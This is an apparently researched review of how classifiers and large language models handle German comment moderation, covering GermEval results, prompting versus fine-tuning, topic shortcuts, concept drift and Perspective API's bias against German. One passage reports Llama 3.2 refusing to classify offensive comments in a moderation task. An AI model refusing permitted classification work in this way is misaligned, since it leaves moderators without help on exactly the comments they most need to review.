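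Disagreement between people limits how often a classifier can match their individual judgments. If three in five people would reject a comment, no single answer can match more than three in five. Estimating this limit for a whole dataset takes many votes per comment, because too few make the limit look higher than it is. With five votes, for example, a comment that 30% of people would reject has a 17% chance of receiving no rejections and so looking undisputed. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) examines this problem for emotion labels.

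A classifier may also be unable to match human agreement when the annotators have information that it lacks. In simulations by Richie and colleagues, models fell below the annotators' agreement when they lacked information that mattered enough to the annotators' decisions. Classifiers for German comments often lack such information, and more training on the comment text will not supply it. Examples are the post fragments missing from the GermEval 2021 release and the Rheinische Post moderators' knowledge of particular accounts.

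## Do large language models do better?

Large language models that classify German comments from written instructions alone usually do worse than models fine-tuned on labelled examples. The clearest exceptions involve GPT-4o, a model from May 2024.

Prompting means giving a model instructions instead of training it on the task. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instructions, often with a definition of each category, and a few-shot prompt adds some labelled examples. Neither changes the model itself, so a newsroom could change its rules by rewriting the prompt, without paying anyone to label thousands of comments. Researchers can also fine-tune a large language model, so a fair comparison has to separate the effect of model size from the effect of training on the task.

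### Small open models on the talk show comments

Leitner and Rehm ran the most direct comparison with the GermEval 2021 results. They used four open models from 2024: Llama 3.2, EuroLLM, Teuken and the German BübleLM. They fine-tuned BübleLM but did not prompt it. Their prompts were in German, defined the categories and asked for a one-word answer. The few-shot prompts added eight random examples of each category. The table shows macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

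| Model | Toxic: zero-shot | Toxic: few-shot | Toxic: fine-tuned | Engaging: zero-shot | Engaging: few-shot | Engaging: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| EuroLLM (9 billion) | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Teuken (7 billion) | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| BübleLM | | | 0.67 | | | 0.67 |

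A program that never flags anything scores 0.39 on toxic comments, so two of the three zero-shot results are worthless. The best result, 0.60, is only about 0.1 higher than random flagging would score.

The fine-tuned models did about as well as the 2021 winners. Leitner and Rehm must have averaged the class scores, because the GermEval formula would turn EuroLLM's zero-shot precision and recall for toxic comments into 0.52, not 0.40. Calculated their way, the 2021 winners scored about 0.71 for toxic comments and 0.70 for engaging ones. The new models are several times larger than GBERT and GELECTRA, but the best of them reached 0.70 and 0.67. (The 2021 winner for toxic comments averaged 60 models, though, and these are single ones.)

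Some prompting errors had little to do with understanding German. In the zero-shot tests, only 79% of EuroLLM's answers were a single word. Leitner and Rehm could extract the label from a longer answer that contained exactly one. Other answers contained several labels, a misspelt one such as "OPFN" for "OFFN", or an unrelated word such as "Zombies". These presumably counted as errors.

Llama 3.2 also refused to classify some texts because they were offensive. That is a serious fault in a moderation tool, since it is most likely to refuse the comments that moderators most need to see. A newsroom would need a person to review every comment the model refused to classify.

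Leitner and Rehm warn that the test comments may have leaked into the models' training data. Leakage would normally raise the scores, so it is a poor explanation for the weak results of prompting.

### GPT-4o on newspaper comments

GPT-4o did much better in *Digital Guardians*, published in January 2025. The study used the 1,592 test comments of the HOCON34k newspaper corpus, 329 of them labelled as hate speech in the corpus's broad sense. GPT-4o received the corpus's rules in its prompt. The researchers compared it with two ready-made services, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API, and with a BERT model that the corpus's creators had fine-tuned on HOCON34k. The services apply their own definitions of harmful or toxic content. These are the results on the original labels, with some of the false alarms calculated from the published precision and recall:

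| System | Precision | Recall | False alarms, of 1,263 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 52.1% | 68.5% | 207 |
| GPT-4o, one example | 46.6% | 77.0% | 290 |
| GPT-4o, four examples | 51.0% | 69.2% | 219 |
| Moderation API | 37.7% | 70.3% | 383 |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.38 | 45.2% | 46.8% | 187 |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.5 | 58.8% | 27.7% | 64 |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.8 | 85.7% | 1.8% | 1 |
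| Fine-tuned BERT, threshold 0.523 | 32.7% | 85.1% | 577 |

GPT-4o, prompted with one example, found more of the hate speech than the Moderation API and raised fewer false alarms. BERT found more than GPT-4o, but it also flagged nearly half of the acceptable comments.

That was deliberate. The moderators involved in the corpus wanted as few misses as possible and could tolerate false alarms because people review every comment anyway. The creators therefore chose BERT's threshold to maximise a score that rewards recall. Half of this score is F2, which counts a missed comment four times as heavily as a false alarm:

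$$F_2 = \frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP + 4\,FN + FP}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of hate speech comments found, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of false alarms. (*Digital Guardians* prints the formula with a 9 in place of each 5, but its results match the correct formula.) BERT found 280 comments, missed 49 and raised 577 false alarms, which gives an F2 of 0.644. GPT-4o also scored 0.644 without examples, and 0.681 with one example.

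The other half of the score is a rescaled correlation between the predictions and the labels, which penalises false alarms more. GPT-4o with one example reached 0.706 on the combined score, and BERT reached 0.652.

The study reports BERT's results at only one threshold. To match GPT-4o with one example at a higher one, BERT would have had to lose 287 of its 577 false alarms and only 27 of its 280 correct flags. That is a lot to expect from a change of threshold, so GPT-4o was probably the better classifier on these comments. (Its lead grew after the relabelling described in the previous section, but that review favoured GPT-4o.)

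GPT-4o answered only yes or no, so moderators had no threshold to adjust. Adding an example to the prompt worked a little like lowering a threshold, producing more correct flags but also 83 more false alarms. Nobody could have predicted this effect from the prompt's wording, and using four examples nearly reversed it. GPT-4o's answers also varied slightly when the researchers repeated the same request.

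### Rare categories in extremist tweets

Prompting did worst on categories that are rare and narrowly defined. Felser, Spranger and Siegel (2025), in *Overview of the GermEval 2025 Shared Task on Harmful Content Detection*, describe a competition on German tweets from the network of a right-wing extremist group, collected between 2014 and 2016. It had three tasks, none of which is the same as detecting toxicity or hate speech:

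- Calls to action are requests to do something specific, including lawful things such as attending a demonstration. They made up 9.7% of the tweets.
- Attacks on the democratic order fall into four classes: subversive (wanting to overthrow the government by force), agitation, lawful criticism, and nothing. Only 0.8% of the tweets were subversive.
- Violence covers tweets with a disturbingly positive attitude to violence, in this competition as a yes-or-no label. They made up 7.2%.

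The annotators often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.4 on each task.

Two teams tested how well prompting works. Göttfert, Huber and Mariani (2025), in *NLPeace@GermEval Shared Task 2025*, gave Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, four examples in its prompt. Ludwig and Altmann (2025), in *Munich_Z@GermEval Shared Task 2025*, tried four kinds of prompt with three open models on the democratic order task. The table gives each team's better prompted result on the hidden test data, as macro-F1 from 0 to 100. The last column is calculated from the class shares.

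| Task | Best system, fine-tuned | Prompted system | Always choosing the commonest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to action | 86.98 | 53.93 | 47.5 |
| Attacks on the democratic order | 71.22 | 38.11 | 22.9 |
| Violence | 86.76 | 71.44 | 48.1 |

Size alone doesn't explain the winners' advantage. A German model with 1 billion parameters, far smaller than the prompted models, won on calls to action. A large language model, the 7-billion-parameter LLäMmlein, won on violence after its team fine-tuned it. For the democratic order, Köpcke (2025) combined three fine-tuned BERT-type models in *nymera@GermEval Shared Task 2025*.

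Ludwig and Altmann's prompts had looked more promising in development, where their best combination, Command-R+ with examples in the prompt, scored 57 on a sample with 50 tweets from each class. Most of the drop to 38 on the test data is to be expected from the change in class proportions. On average, their models recognised only 62% of the harmless tweets in the development sample. At that rate, they would wrongly flag about 1,020 of the 2,690 harmless test tweets, twice the total number of tweets in the other three classes. This problem is harder to see in a balanced sample because it contains so few harmless tweets.

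The prompted models also interpreted the categories differently from the annotators. Every model misclassified a tweet saying that someone should shoot a certain man, which the annotators had labelled "nothing" because the threat was not aimed at the state. The annotators had also labelled as subversive some tweets that demanded that Chancellor Merkel go but did not mention force. The written definition required force, so a model that followed it closely would have misclassified those tweets.

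Small changes in a prompt's wording also affected scores. When Göttfert and colleagues corrected one spelling mistake in a prompt for Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba, the model's score for detecting calls to action rose from 46 to 52.

Their fine-tuned BERT model scored 98 for violence on the trial tweets but 76 on the test data, because the trial tweets were also in the training data, which the team discovered only after the deadline. Mixtral, which had no training on the task, scored about the same on both. The overlap therefore inflated BERT's lead over Mixtral to 28 points on the trial tweets, compared with 5 on the test data.

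### A much larger model in 2026

The 2026 competition used tweets from the same kind of network and split violence into six classes. KONVENS's *Workshops, GermEval, Tutorials* (2026) also announced a fourth task, defamation under the German criminal code. One team won all four tasks. Its comparison of prompting and fine-tuning is the most informative because it used both methods on the same models.

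Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, tested models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and one with 128 billion, Mistral Medium 3.5. They did not write the prompts by hand. The 128-billion-parameter model proposed candidates, and a program kept those that scored best on a small sample of training tweets. These are macro-F1 scores on held-back training data, averaged over the best three of five runs:

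| Task | 128 billion, prompted | 128 billion, fine-tuned | Best smaller model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to action (2 classes) | 79.4 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| Attacks on the democratic order (4 classes) | 35.1 | 70.8 | 68.4 |
| Violence (6 classes) | 36.0 | 59.2 | 55.8 |
| Defamation (2 classes) | 71.1 | 83.8 | 82.0 |

Fine-tuning improved the largest model by about 20 points on average. After fine-tuning, the largest model was at most 3.5 points better than the best smaller one, so for these tasks a newsroom would gain far more from fine-tuning on labelled examples than from using a bigger model.

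The 20 points may somewhat overstate the weakness of prompting. The program tested candidate prompts on samples with equal numbers from each class, although 87 to 97% of the tweets in each task belonged to the most common class. Prompts that made a model cautious therefore had little advantage in these tests, a problem Ludwig and Altmann also ran into.

### Nine votes for each tweet

The winning systems each combined nine fine-tuned models and chose the label with the most votes. Steigerwald and colleagues divided the training tweets into five parts and trained each of three types of model five times, leaving out a different part each time. They kept the three versions of each type that did best on the part left out.

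As with the averaged models of 2021, the gain depends on the voters making different mistakes. If nine voters were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 98% of the time on a yes-or-no question. To make the errors differ, the team varied three things:

- **The underlying model.** Each winning system used at least two.
- **The training method.** Some voters learned to write the label as text. Others had an added layer that calculated a score for each class, as in the BERT classifiers.
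- **The training data.** Some voters learned all four tasks together and others only one. For the democratic order, three voters saw no harmless tweets at all in training.

Those last three voters can never choose "nothing", the right label for most tweets, but this does little harm because they cannot outvote the other six when at least five of those agree on a label. When the six are more divided, the three push doubtful tweets into the rare classes that a classifier would otherwise miss.

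On the hidden test data, the systems scored 89.56 for calls to action, 71.63 for attacks on the democratic order, 54.84 for violence and 83.02 for defamation. Voting seems to have contributed much less than fine-tuning. Averaged over five runs, a single fine-tuned 128-billion-parameter model came within one point of the winning systems' internal estimates for calls to action and defamation, and within about 3.5 points for violence and attacks on the democratic order.

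The team trained 469 models, which took roughly 4,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs). Running the nine voters one after another takes about 6 to 13 seconds per tweet. At that speed, the roughly 26,000 comments Der Standard received each day in 2017 would take 43 to 94 hours to process. Running the voters side by side is faster but requires more memory, 50 to 75 gigabytes for nine small models and 240 to 530 if some of them are the largest one. Köpcke's three BERT-type models would need much less computing, and they scored 71.22 for the democratic order in 2025, although on different test data.

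### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the number of classes. The best score for violence fell from 86.76 with two classes in 2025 to 54.84 with six in 2026, although the 2026 system was more elaborate. In 2026 a model had to distinguish approving of violence from glorifying it, and the training data contained only 27 real examples of glorification. Fine-tuning also scored lower with more classes, but prompting usually dropped further. Steigerwald and colleagues found gaps between the two methods of 7 and 13 points on the yes-or-no tasks and 23 and 36 points on the others.

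The rarity of a category also affects precision. About a fifth of the newspaper comments given to GPT-4o were hate speech, so its precision stayed near 50% despite a moderate number of false alarms. The same false positive rate would give far lower precision on subversive tweets, which are about 25 times rarer.

How well prompting compares with fine-tuning also depends on which fine-tuned model researchers choose. Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o beat every fine-tuned model they tried on German tweets labelled offensive or not. Without examples, it led the large version of XLM-RoBERTa by 5 points (83.3 to 78.6) and a basic German BERT by 18. With five examples, it scored 85.4.

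Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also mistakenly compare their results with the score of 71.8 that won the toxic-comment task in 2021. They cite GermEval 2021, but their 8,541 tweets match the GermEval 2018 data in size and labels. The right comparisons are the 2018 winner's 76.77 and the roughly 80 that GELECTRA later reached on those tweets. GPT-4o still beats both, but by a smaller margin.

They suspect that the tweets were in GPT-4o's training data, since its zero-shot scores on four English datasets were far below those of the fine-tuned models. This is plausible because the tweets and their labels had been public for years. But the task was also easy to prompt for, with only two classes and a label close to the everyday meaning of "offensive". The published results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Other prompted models did much worse on the same tweets. OpenAI's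 o3-mini, which works through intermediate steps before answering, averaged 66.6, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points between runs.

Perhaps the most important difference is how closely the labels follow a rule that researchers can write down. An experiment on English data suggests how much a model gains from seeing a particular team's labels. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 35 datasets about hate speech and related subjects. Across 17 tasks, the model averaged 50.4 before fine-tuning, 56.4 after training on every dataset except the one being tested, and 70.3 when the training included examples from that dataset. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which was given only instructions, averaged 55.3.

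Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how each dataset's annotators had labelled, rather than from learning about hate speech in general. Edman and colleagues gave the models no annotation guidelines, so better prompts might have closed some of the gap. But guidelines cannot include habits that the annotators never wrote down, such as treating "Merkel must go" as a call to overthrow the state. Copying such habits raises a fine-tuned model's test score, whether or not a newsroom would want them.

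### Using a large model to build a small one

The two methods can also be combined. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 whether a tweet was "abwertend" ("pejorative"), and repeated the question for each adjective in a list. They recorded the probability that each answer would begin with "yes". They then used labelled tweets to train a very small classifier, with about 76,000 parameters, to turn these probabilities into a decision.

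This raised the score on the German tweets to 78.1, from 70.0 when the same model judged the tweets directly. Llama's responses about the adjectives evidently captured more about the tweets than its direct answers did, and the small classifier learned the annotators' threshold from the labelled examples. Moderators could also see which adjectives contributed to a decision. However, the system has to query the large model once for every adjective.

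Large models can also supply training data. Steigerwald and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write 2,634 tweets for the rarest classes, but did not measure whether these helped. GPT-4o labelled the training comments in *ToxiREX*, a dataset in six languages including German. The model marked roughly 30 to 40% of them as possibly toxic, while people marked about half of the test comments that way. GPT-4o may have been more lenient, or the gap may exist because the two samples differ. Either way, a classifier trained on GPT-4o's labels would learn its standard.

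### The newest models

None of these German results comes from the leading models of late 2026. GPT-4o and o3-mini date from 2024 and early 2025, and the largest model in the 2026 competition was open and ran in compressed form. Newer models may follow complicated definitions much better, so their scores can't be estimated from these older ones.

More recent evaluations have begun to use better test data. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tests GPT-5.1, without examples in the prompt, on representative samples of posts in several languages, so harmful posts are about as rare as they are in practice. A useful test for a German newsroom would also use a representative sample, but of comments too recent to be in any model's training data, and would put the newsroom's own rules in the prompt. It would include a well-tuned smaller model, with its threshold set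 to match the large model's recall, so that the two can be compared by their number of false alarms.

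## Do the classifiers work on other forums, topics and years?

Classifiers usually do worse on comments from another forum or a later year, and sometimes hardly better than guessing. Some of the drop comes from differences in language and forum rules. The rest comes from an inflated original score, because the classifier had learned to recognise a topic or a writer instead of the offence.

### How a topic can stand in for abuse

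Suppose researchers collect 1,000 comments from angry threads and find that 300 are toxic. The word "Heizungsgesetz" ("heating law") appears in 60 of the comments, 54 of them toxic. A classifier that flags every comment containing this word is correct for 90% of them, and it will do about as well on test comments from the same threads. On another forum, 200 comments mention the heating law and only 10 are toxic. The classifier flags all 200, including "Wann tritt das Heizungsgesetz in Kraft?" ("When does the heating law take effect?"), so its precision on these comments drops to 5%. A transformer could take the surrounding words into account, but training does little to teach it to when the word alone already predicts the label of most comments that contain it.

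*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) argues that the way researchers collect data makes such shortcuts common. Because at most about 3% of tweets are abusive, many researchers search for tweets on topics that attract abuse.

Wiegand and colleagues ran the same simple classifier on six datasets, most of them English. On five of them, it scored higher when a larger share of the abusive posts contained an openly abusive word. The exception was a widely used set of 16,165 tweets labelled for sexism and racism. Only 44% of its abusive tweets contained such a word, but the classifier still reached a macro-F1 of 80.5.

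Many of these tweets were about women as football commentators, so "football" and "commentator" appeared almost only in abusive tweets. Two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and one account had written 99% of the racist ones. When Wiegand and colleagues tried the classifier on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport, it flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive.

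Classifiers trained on the other five datasets scored only 59 to 65 on the sexism and racism tweets. Differences between the labels probably explain some of that loss. But a classifier can still work well on a different platform. The two largest datasets, which came closer to random samples, contained Wikipedia comments and tweets respectively. A classifier trained on either one scored about 85 on the other, compared with 87 or 88 on its own data.

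Researchers still select comments by keyword. *Mapping Toxic Comments Across Demographics* (Fillies, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) used a list of toxic words to choose German comments from Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and 16.7% of the comments were problematic. Data chosen this way can contain too little abuse that avoids the listed words.

### Tests between German datasets

Assenmacher and colleagues tested their models on comments from the Austrian newspaper Der Standard as well as the Rheinische Post. The GBERT model trained on comments that at least two crowdworkers had rejected had an AUROC of 0.889 on its own test data but only 0.65 on the Der Standard comments. Random guessing would give 0.5 on either.

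In the other direction, a model trained on Der Standard did close to guessing when predicting the Rheinische Post moderators' decisions, while a model trained on the Rheinische Post's own comments reached 0.791. Assenmacher and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of Austrian training data, only 1,060 usable comments. The two newspapers also differ in their rules, readers and topics, and the test cannot separate these causes.

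In *Generalizability of Abusive Language Detection Models on Homogeneous German Datasets*, Seemann, Lee and colleagues (2023) chose four datasets that should have made it easier for a classifier to transfer from one to another. Three came from GermEval and the fourth from HASOC, a separate series of competitions on hate speech and offensive content. The table shows the macro-F1 of their BERT models, averaged over three runs.

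| Training data | 2018 tweets | 2019 tweets | 2021 Facebook comments | HASOC posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 67.6 | 68.6 | 58.6 | 46.7 |
| GermEval 2018 | 67.6 | 67.1 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| GermEval 2018 and 2019 | 72.6 | 70.8 | 46.7 | 58.4 |
| GermEval 2018, 2019 and 2021 | 72.7 | 71.5 | 57.2 | 57.6 |

The 2018 model lost little on the 2019 tweets, which share its platform, annotation guidelines and main subject. Its drop on the 2021 comments seems small only because the model trained on those comments was so weak. The GermEval 2021 winner scored about 71 on them. The HASOC model was even weaker because it almost never flagged anything, so beating it is not evidence of good transfer.

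Seemann and colleagues suggest that the 2021 comments were difficult partly because annotators had access to the discussion and the models did not. This is plausible, but their error analysis is poor evidence for it. They count at least 460 toxic comments that a pooled model missed, but the test set contains only 350. They probably swapped the two labels in this part of the analysis, which would also explain why the "toxic" comments they print look harmless. One reads only "das ist leider auch wahr" ("unfortunately that's true too").

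### Writing texts to fool a model

Test data from the same source as the training data rarely reveal a shortcut, so some researchers ask people to look for the mistakes. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, did this for German hate speech, which they define as abuse of marginalised groups or of people as members of them. They began with a GELECTRA model trained on several existing datasets, including the Rheinische Post comments, and collected new examples in four rounds:

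1. Annotators wrote whatever they thought would fool the model, and saw its answer at once. They succeeded with 41% of their texts.
2. The researchers machine-translated English texts from a similar project. Annotators checked those that the model got wrong.
3. The model classified a million sentences from German newspapers and flagged 8,056 as hate speech. Annotators checked 3,227 of these, and only 48 kept the label.
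4. Annotators changed difficult examples just enough to reverse the correct label.

After each round, the researchers retrained the model, so annotators had to find new weaknesses. The resulting dataset, GAHD, has 10,996 examples, 42% of them hate speech.

Training on GAHD raised the model's macro-F1 on the GAHD test data from 62 to 82. That comparison is somewhat biased against the original model, since many of the examples were included because it misclassified them. HateCheck, a separate set of short constructed sentences that each test one ability, is better evidence. The table gives the share the model classified correctly.

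| Type of sentence in HateCheck | Before GAHD | After GAHD |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral statement that mentions a protected group | 36% | 94% |
| Quotation of hate speech in order to condemn it | 29% | 70% |
| Hateful statement reversed by a negation | 24% | 58% |
| Abuse of an unprotected group, such as a profession | 62% | 95% |
| Hate speech with spaces between the letters | 48% | 70% |
| Hate speech with neighbouring letters swapped | 96% | 82% |
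| All sentences | 77% | 89% |

Most of the original errors were false alarms. The model had apparently learned to associate certain subjects with hate speech, much as the classifier trained on sexist tweets had learned to associate football with sexism. Training on GAHD corrected many of these errors but made the model worse at recognising swapped letters. Its score on ordinary online comments also fell slightly.

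The variety of training examples mattered more than their number. Adding 800 examples from a single round raised accuracy on HateCheck by less than 3 points at best, while adding 800 drawn from all four rounds raised it by 10. Using all 7,701 examples raised it by only 12.

GPT-4, given five examples in its prompt, scored 83 on the GAHD test data, about the same as the retrained GELECTRA model. The large language models that Goldzycher and colleagues tested all failed on the same 30 texts. These texts were all acceptable, and many were arguments against hate or reports of hate crimes.

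### New topics, codes and spellings

Even a classifier that works well on its own forum can become outdated. Researchers call this concept drift, a change over time in the joint distribution of comments $X$ and labels $y$, which one can write as

$$p_t(X,y) = p_t(X)\,p_t(y \mid X)$$

The first factor changes when people write about new subjects or use new words. The second changes when the same comment should get a different label, perhaps because the newsroom has tightened its rules.

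Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, measured drift in 256,173 comments that readers submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. They trained one classifier on comments from the first year and another on the same number of comments from the whole period. On other comments from the last eight months, the first scored an F1 of 0.590 and the second 0.632.

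The gap between the classifiers grew from 0.04 in November 2019 to 0.12 in March 2020, when commenters began discussing the pandemic. "Corona" appeared 3,019 times in March and April, and new topics also brought in words such as "Maskenpflicht" ("mask mandate") and "Hamsterkauf" ("panic buying"). The second classifier's score also fell, from 0.693 to 0.572, even though its training data included some pandemic comments, so missing vocabulary explains only part of the decline.

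Justen and colleagues also divided the comments into five four-month periods, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. Scores fell by up to 0.31 when the test comments were newer than the training comments, but by little or nothing when they were older. One explanation is that people keep mentioning old stories, so newer training comments cover some older topics as well as new ones.

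These classifiers only counted words and word pairs, so a transformer's performance might drop less, but it would probably still drop. Justen and colleagues cite an Italian study in which BERT's F1 score fell by 0.23 over six months of test data and a simpler classifier's fell by 0.28. There is less evidence on large language models. *Hatevolution* (2025), which tests 20 of them on changing hate speech, notes that earlier work used BERT-type or older models.

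Some changes in language are deliberate. *Right-wing German Hate Speech on Twitter* (2019) found usernames ending in 88, which stands for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, and others ending in 18, which stands for Adolf Hitler. A filter cannot simply block these numbers, because they also occur in birth years and football results. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025), a study of the far right on TikTok, describes coded language as hard to moderate because it has several meanings and keeps changing.

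Spelling tricks hide words the classifier would otherwise recognize. If a commenter puts spaces between the letters of an insult, the model receives single letters instead of the word. Google's and OpenAI's moderation services also missed altered spellings such as "chhhhinese" in the GAHD data.

Fillies, Theisen and colleagues respond to this rapid change in *A novel German TikTok hate speech dataset* (2025), which contains 10,586 comments from the platform, which is popular with teenagers. Three annotators used 32 labels developed with experts on online extremism, and marked 13.76% of the comments as hateful. Much of the hate was directed at politicians, especially Greens, and at women and immigrants. A classifier trained when most political abuse was about Merkel and refugees has had fewer examples of the insults that people now use for other politicians, such as the Greens.

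A model trained on talk show comments from the first half of 2019 would encounter all of these changes if it were used in 2026. Its training comments were written when Merkel was still chancellor, before the pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Some words have changed meaning too. "Querdenker" was a compliment for an unconventional thinker until 2020, when opponents of the pandemic measures adopted it and many people began using it as an insult. GBERT and GELECTRA also date from 2020, so most of their pretraining text predates this change. GermEval 2021 tested the models on comments only about a year and a half newer than the training data. How much further their performance would drop by 2026 is unknown.

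### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Pooling datasets helps when they resemble the target data. In experiments by Seemann and colleagues, combining the 2018 and 2019 tweets raised scores on both by about 3 points, averaged over five types of classifier. It did not help on the 2021 Facebook comments, and adding the 2021 training data to the pool did not clearly improve scores on the tweets.

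The labels also have to match. Two multilingual studies treat offensive posts that are not hate speech in opposite ways. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) counts them as negative examples, while *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) merges them with hate speech, which it warns may inflate recall on some datasets. A newsroom that pooled the data from both would train its model on contradictory labels. It would also need to remove duplicates, since one German collection includes material from GermEval, according to *German Hate Speech Datasets* (Bertram, Schäfer and Mandl, 2023).

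Classifiers can also be trained on artificial examples. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports that models trained on its synthetic posts remained competitive on several human-written datasets, none of them German. GAHD is stronger evidence for a German forum, at least for correcting particular mistakes.

The evidence is strongest for training a classifier on labels from the forum where it will be used. A model trained on the Rheinische Post moderators' decisions clearly outperformed one trained on data from Der Standard. In English experiments by Edman and colleagues, most of the improvement likewise came from examples from the target dataset.

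Local labels also go out of date, so a forum has to keep collecting them. The newspaper classifier that had seen recent comments did better, which suggests that retraining helps, but its advantage probably overstates the benefit. It learned from comments written in the same weeks as the test comments, whereas a newsroom that retrains in March has no April comments to learn from. Justen and colleagues recommend retraining regularly and suggest dropping the oldest data, because old data can make a classifier worse on new comments. *Incremental Machine Learning for Text Classification in Comment Moderation Systems* (Wolters, Müller and Riehle, 2022) compares full retraining with updating a model step by step, which could save computation.

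Retraining can fail if moderators read only the comments that the classifier flags. The new labels then correct its false alarms but include none of the abuse it missed, such as comments that use a new code word. Moderators therefore also need to label a random sample of unflagged comments.

### What to test before use

A forum should test a classifier on a random sample of its own comments, newer than anything in the training data and labelled by its own moderators. The sample has to be large. If 5% of comments are toxic, a sample of 2,000 contains only about 100 toxic ones, and a measured recall of 60% could easily be 10 points too high or too low.

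An overall score can still conceal a shortcut. To find one, staff can list the words most strongly associated with the toxic label in the training data, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(w,\text{toxic}) = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{toxic}\mid w)}{P(\text{toxic})}$$

In the invented example, 90% of comments with "Heizungsgesetz" are toxic, compared with 30% of all comments, so the PMI is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6. Swear words are expected near the top of the list, but a law, a party or a sport there is a warning that the classifier may flag harmless comments on that topic. Staff can then run the classifier on random comments containing that word and count the false alarms, as Wiegand and colleagues did with football. If there are many, staff can add more comments containing the word to the training data, as the GermEval 2018 organisers did.

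The forum should also make sure that no writer's comments appear in both the training and test data, as that competition did. It should test the classifier on known insults with altered spellings too. After launch, the forum can repeat the main test on a new random sample every few months, or sooner if a major news event changes what readers write about.

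## Are German and its dialects misjudged more often?

Google's Perspective API gives German texts higher toxicity scores than their English translations. Nobody appears to have measured whether classifiers make more mistakes on Bavarian, Swiss German or Low German than on standard German.

### German tweets and their English translations

Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Bias*, tested Perspective's toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. Among 2.7 million random tweets posted in 11 European countries between 2018 and 2021, those from Germany, Austria and Switzerland had a median score of 0.075, compared with 0.023 for the other countries. The gap was wider in 2.7 million tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, where the median was 0.132 for German and 0.026 for Italian.

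These differences alone do not prove a bias, since German speakers might simply be ruder on Twitter. Nogara and colleagues therefore ran the vaccine tweets through translation software and scored them again. The English versions of the German tweets had a median of only 0.012. In a random sample of 10,000 tweets, the German original typically scored 0.085 higher than its translation. (The paper calls this "8.5% more toxic", but it means 8.5 points on a scale of 100. The relative difference is far larger.)

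Translation software may tone down swear words and slang, which would lower the English scores. Two checks suggest this is not the main explanation. Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation into English. And when the researchers translated Italian tweets into both German and English, the results were similar to the earlier ones, even though no German speaker had written these texts. The second check is more convincing, but the researchers did not publish its figures.

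The German versions of 12,279 Wikipedia summaries also scored higher for toxicity than the English ones. The two versions are not exact translations of each other, but encyclopaedia articles are rarely rude in either language.

The German scores had another oddity. A few exact values, identical to eight decimal places, came up again and again and made up more than 10% of all German scores. Other languages had no such spikes, so this looks more like a technical fault than a reaction to what people wrote. Nogara and colleagues looked for the cause in two places:

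- **Special characters.** German tweets with letters such as ä and ü had a median of 0.08 and those without had 0.07, with spikes in both groups. Swedish tweets had no spikes, and neither did Wikipedia texts in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese.
- **Particular words.** Two simple classifiers could not predict from a tweet's words whether it would get one of the repeated scores. The words most typical of those tweets were common ones such as "nicht" ("not") and "die" ("the"), and tweets without them had spikes too.

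The second check also makes it unlikely that Perspective was mistaking the German article "die" for the English verb, a possibility Lee mentions in *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google's AI Tool*. The cause remains unknown because outsiders cannot inspect the model.

### Four times as many removals

To estimate the effect on moderation, Nogara and colleagues simulated a site that removes every tweet scoring above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, the site would remove ten times as many of the German originals as of their English translations. Across all thresholds tested, the median increase was 430% for tweets and 410% for users, who were scored by averaging the scores of their tweets. Nogara and colleagues summarise this as four times more, though an increase of 430% means more than five times as many. Lee links the fourfold figure to the default threshold, where the paper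 reports a tenfold difference.

These ratios do not show how many people would be affected. If one English translation in 1,000 scored above 0.7, a tenfold increase would mean removing only 1% of the German tweets. The typical German vaccine tweet scores 0.132, which is below any usual threshold.

The study also can't show how many of the extra removals would be mistakes, because nobody labelled the tweets by hand. Some of the German tweets above the threshold may be toxic, and the scores for their translations too low. The experiment does measure unequal treatment of the same content, which is unfair whichever score is right.

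The evidence that Perspective overestimates the more toxic tweets most is weaker than it looks. Nogara and colleagues draw this conclusion from a correlation of 0.9 between the German score and the gap between the German and English scores. Because the German score is part of the gap, the correlation would be about 0.7 even if the two scores were unrelated random numbers with the same spread.

### How can inflated scores miss so much hate?

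In the test on German newspaper comments described earlier, Perspective flagged only 6 of the 329 hateful comments at a threshold of 0.8. That seems to be evidence against a bias towards high scores, especially since the researchers used the highest of six category scores for each comment.

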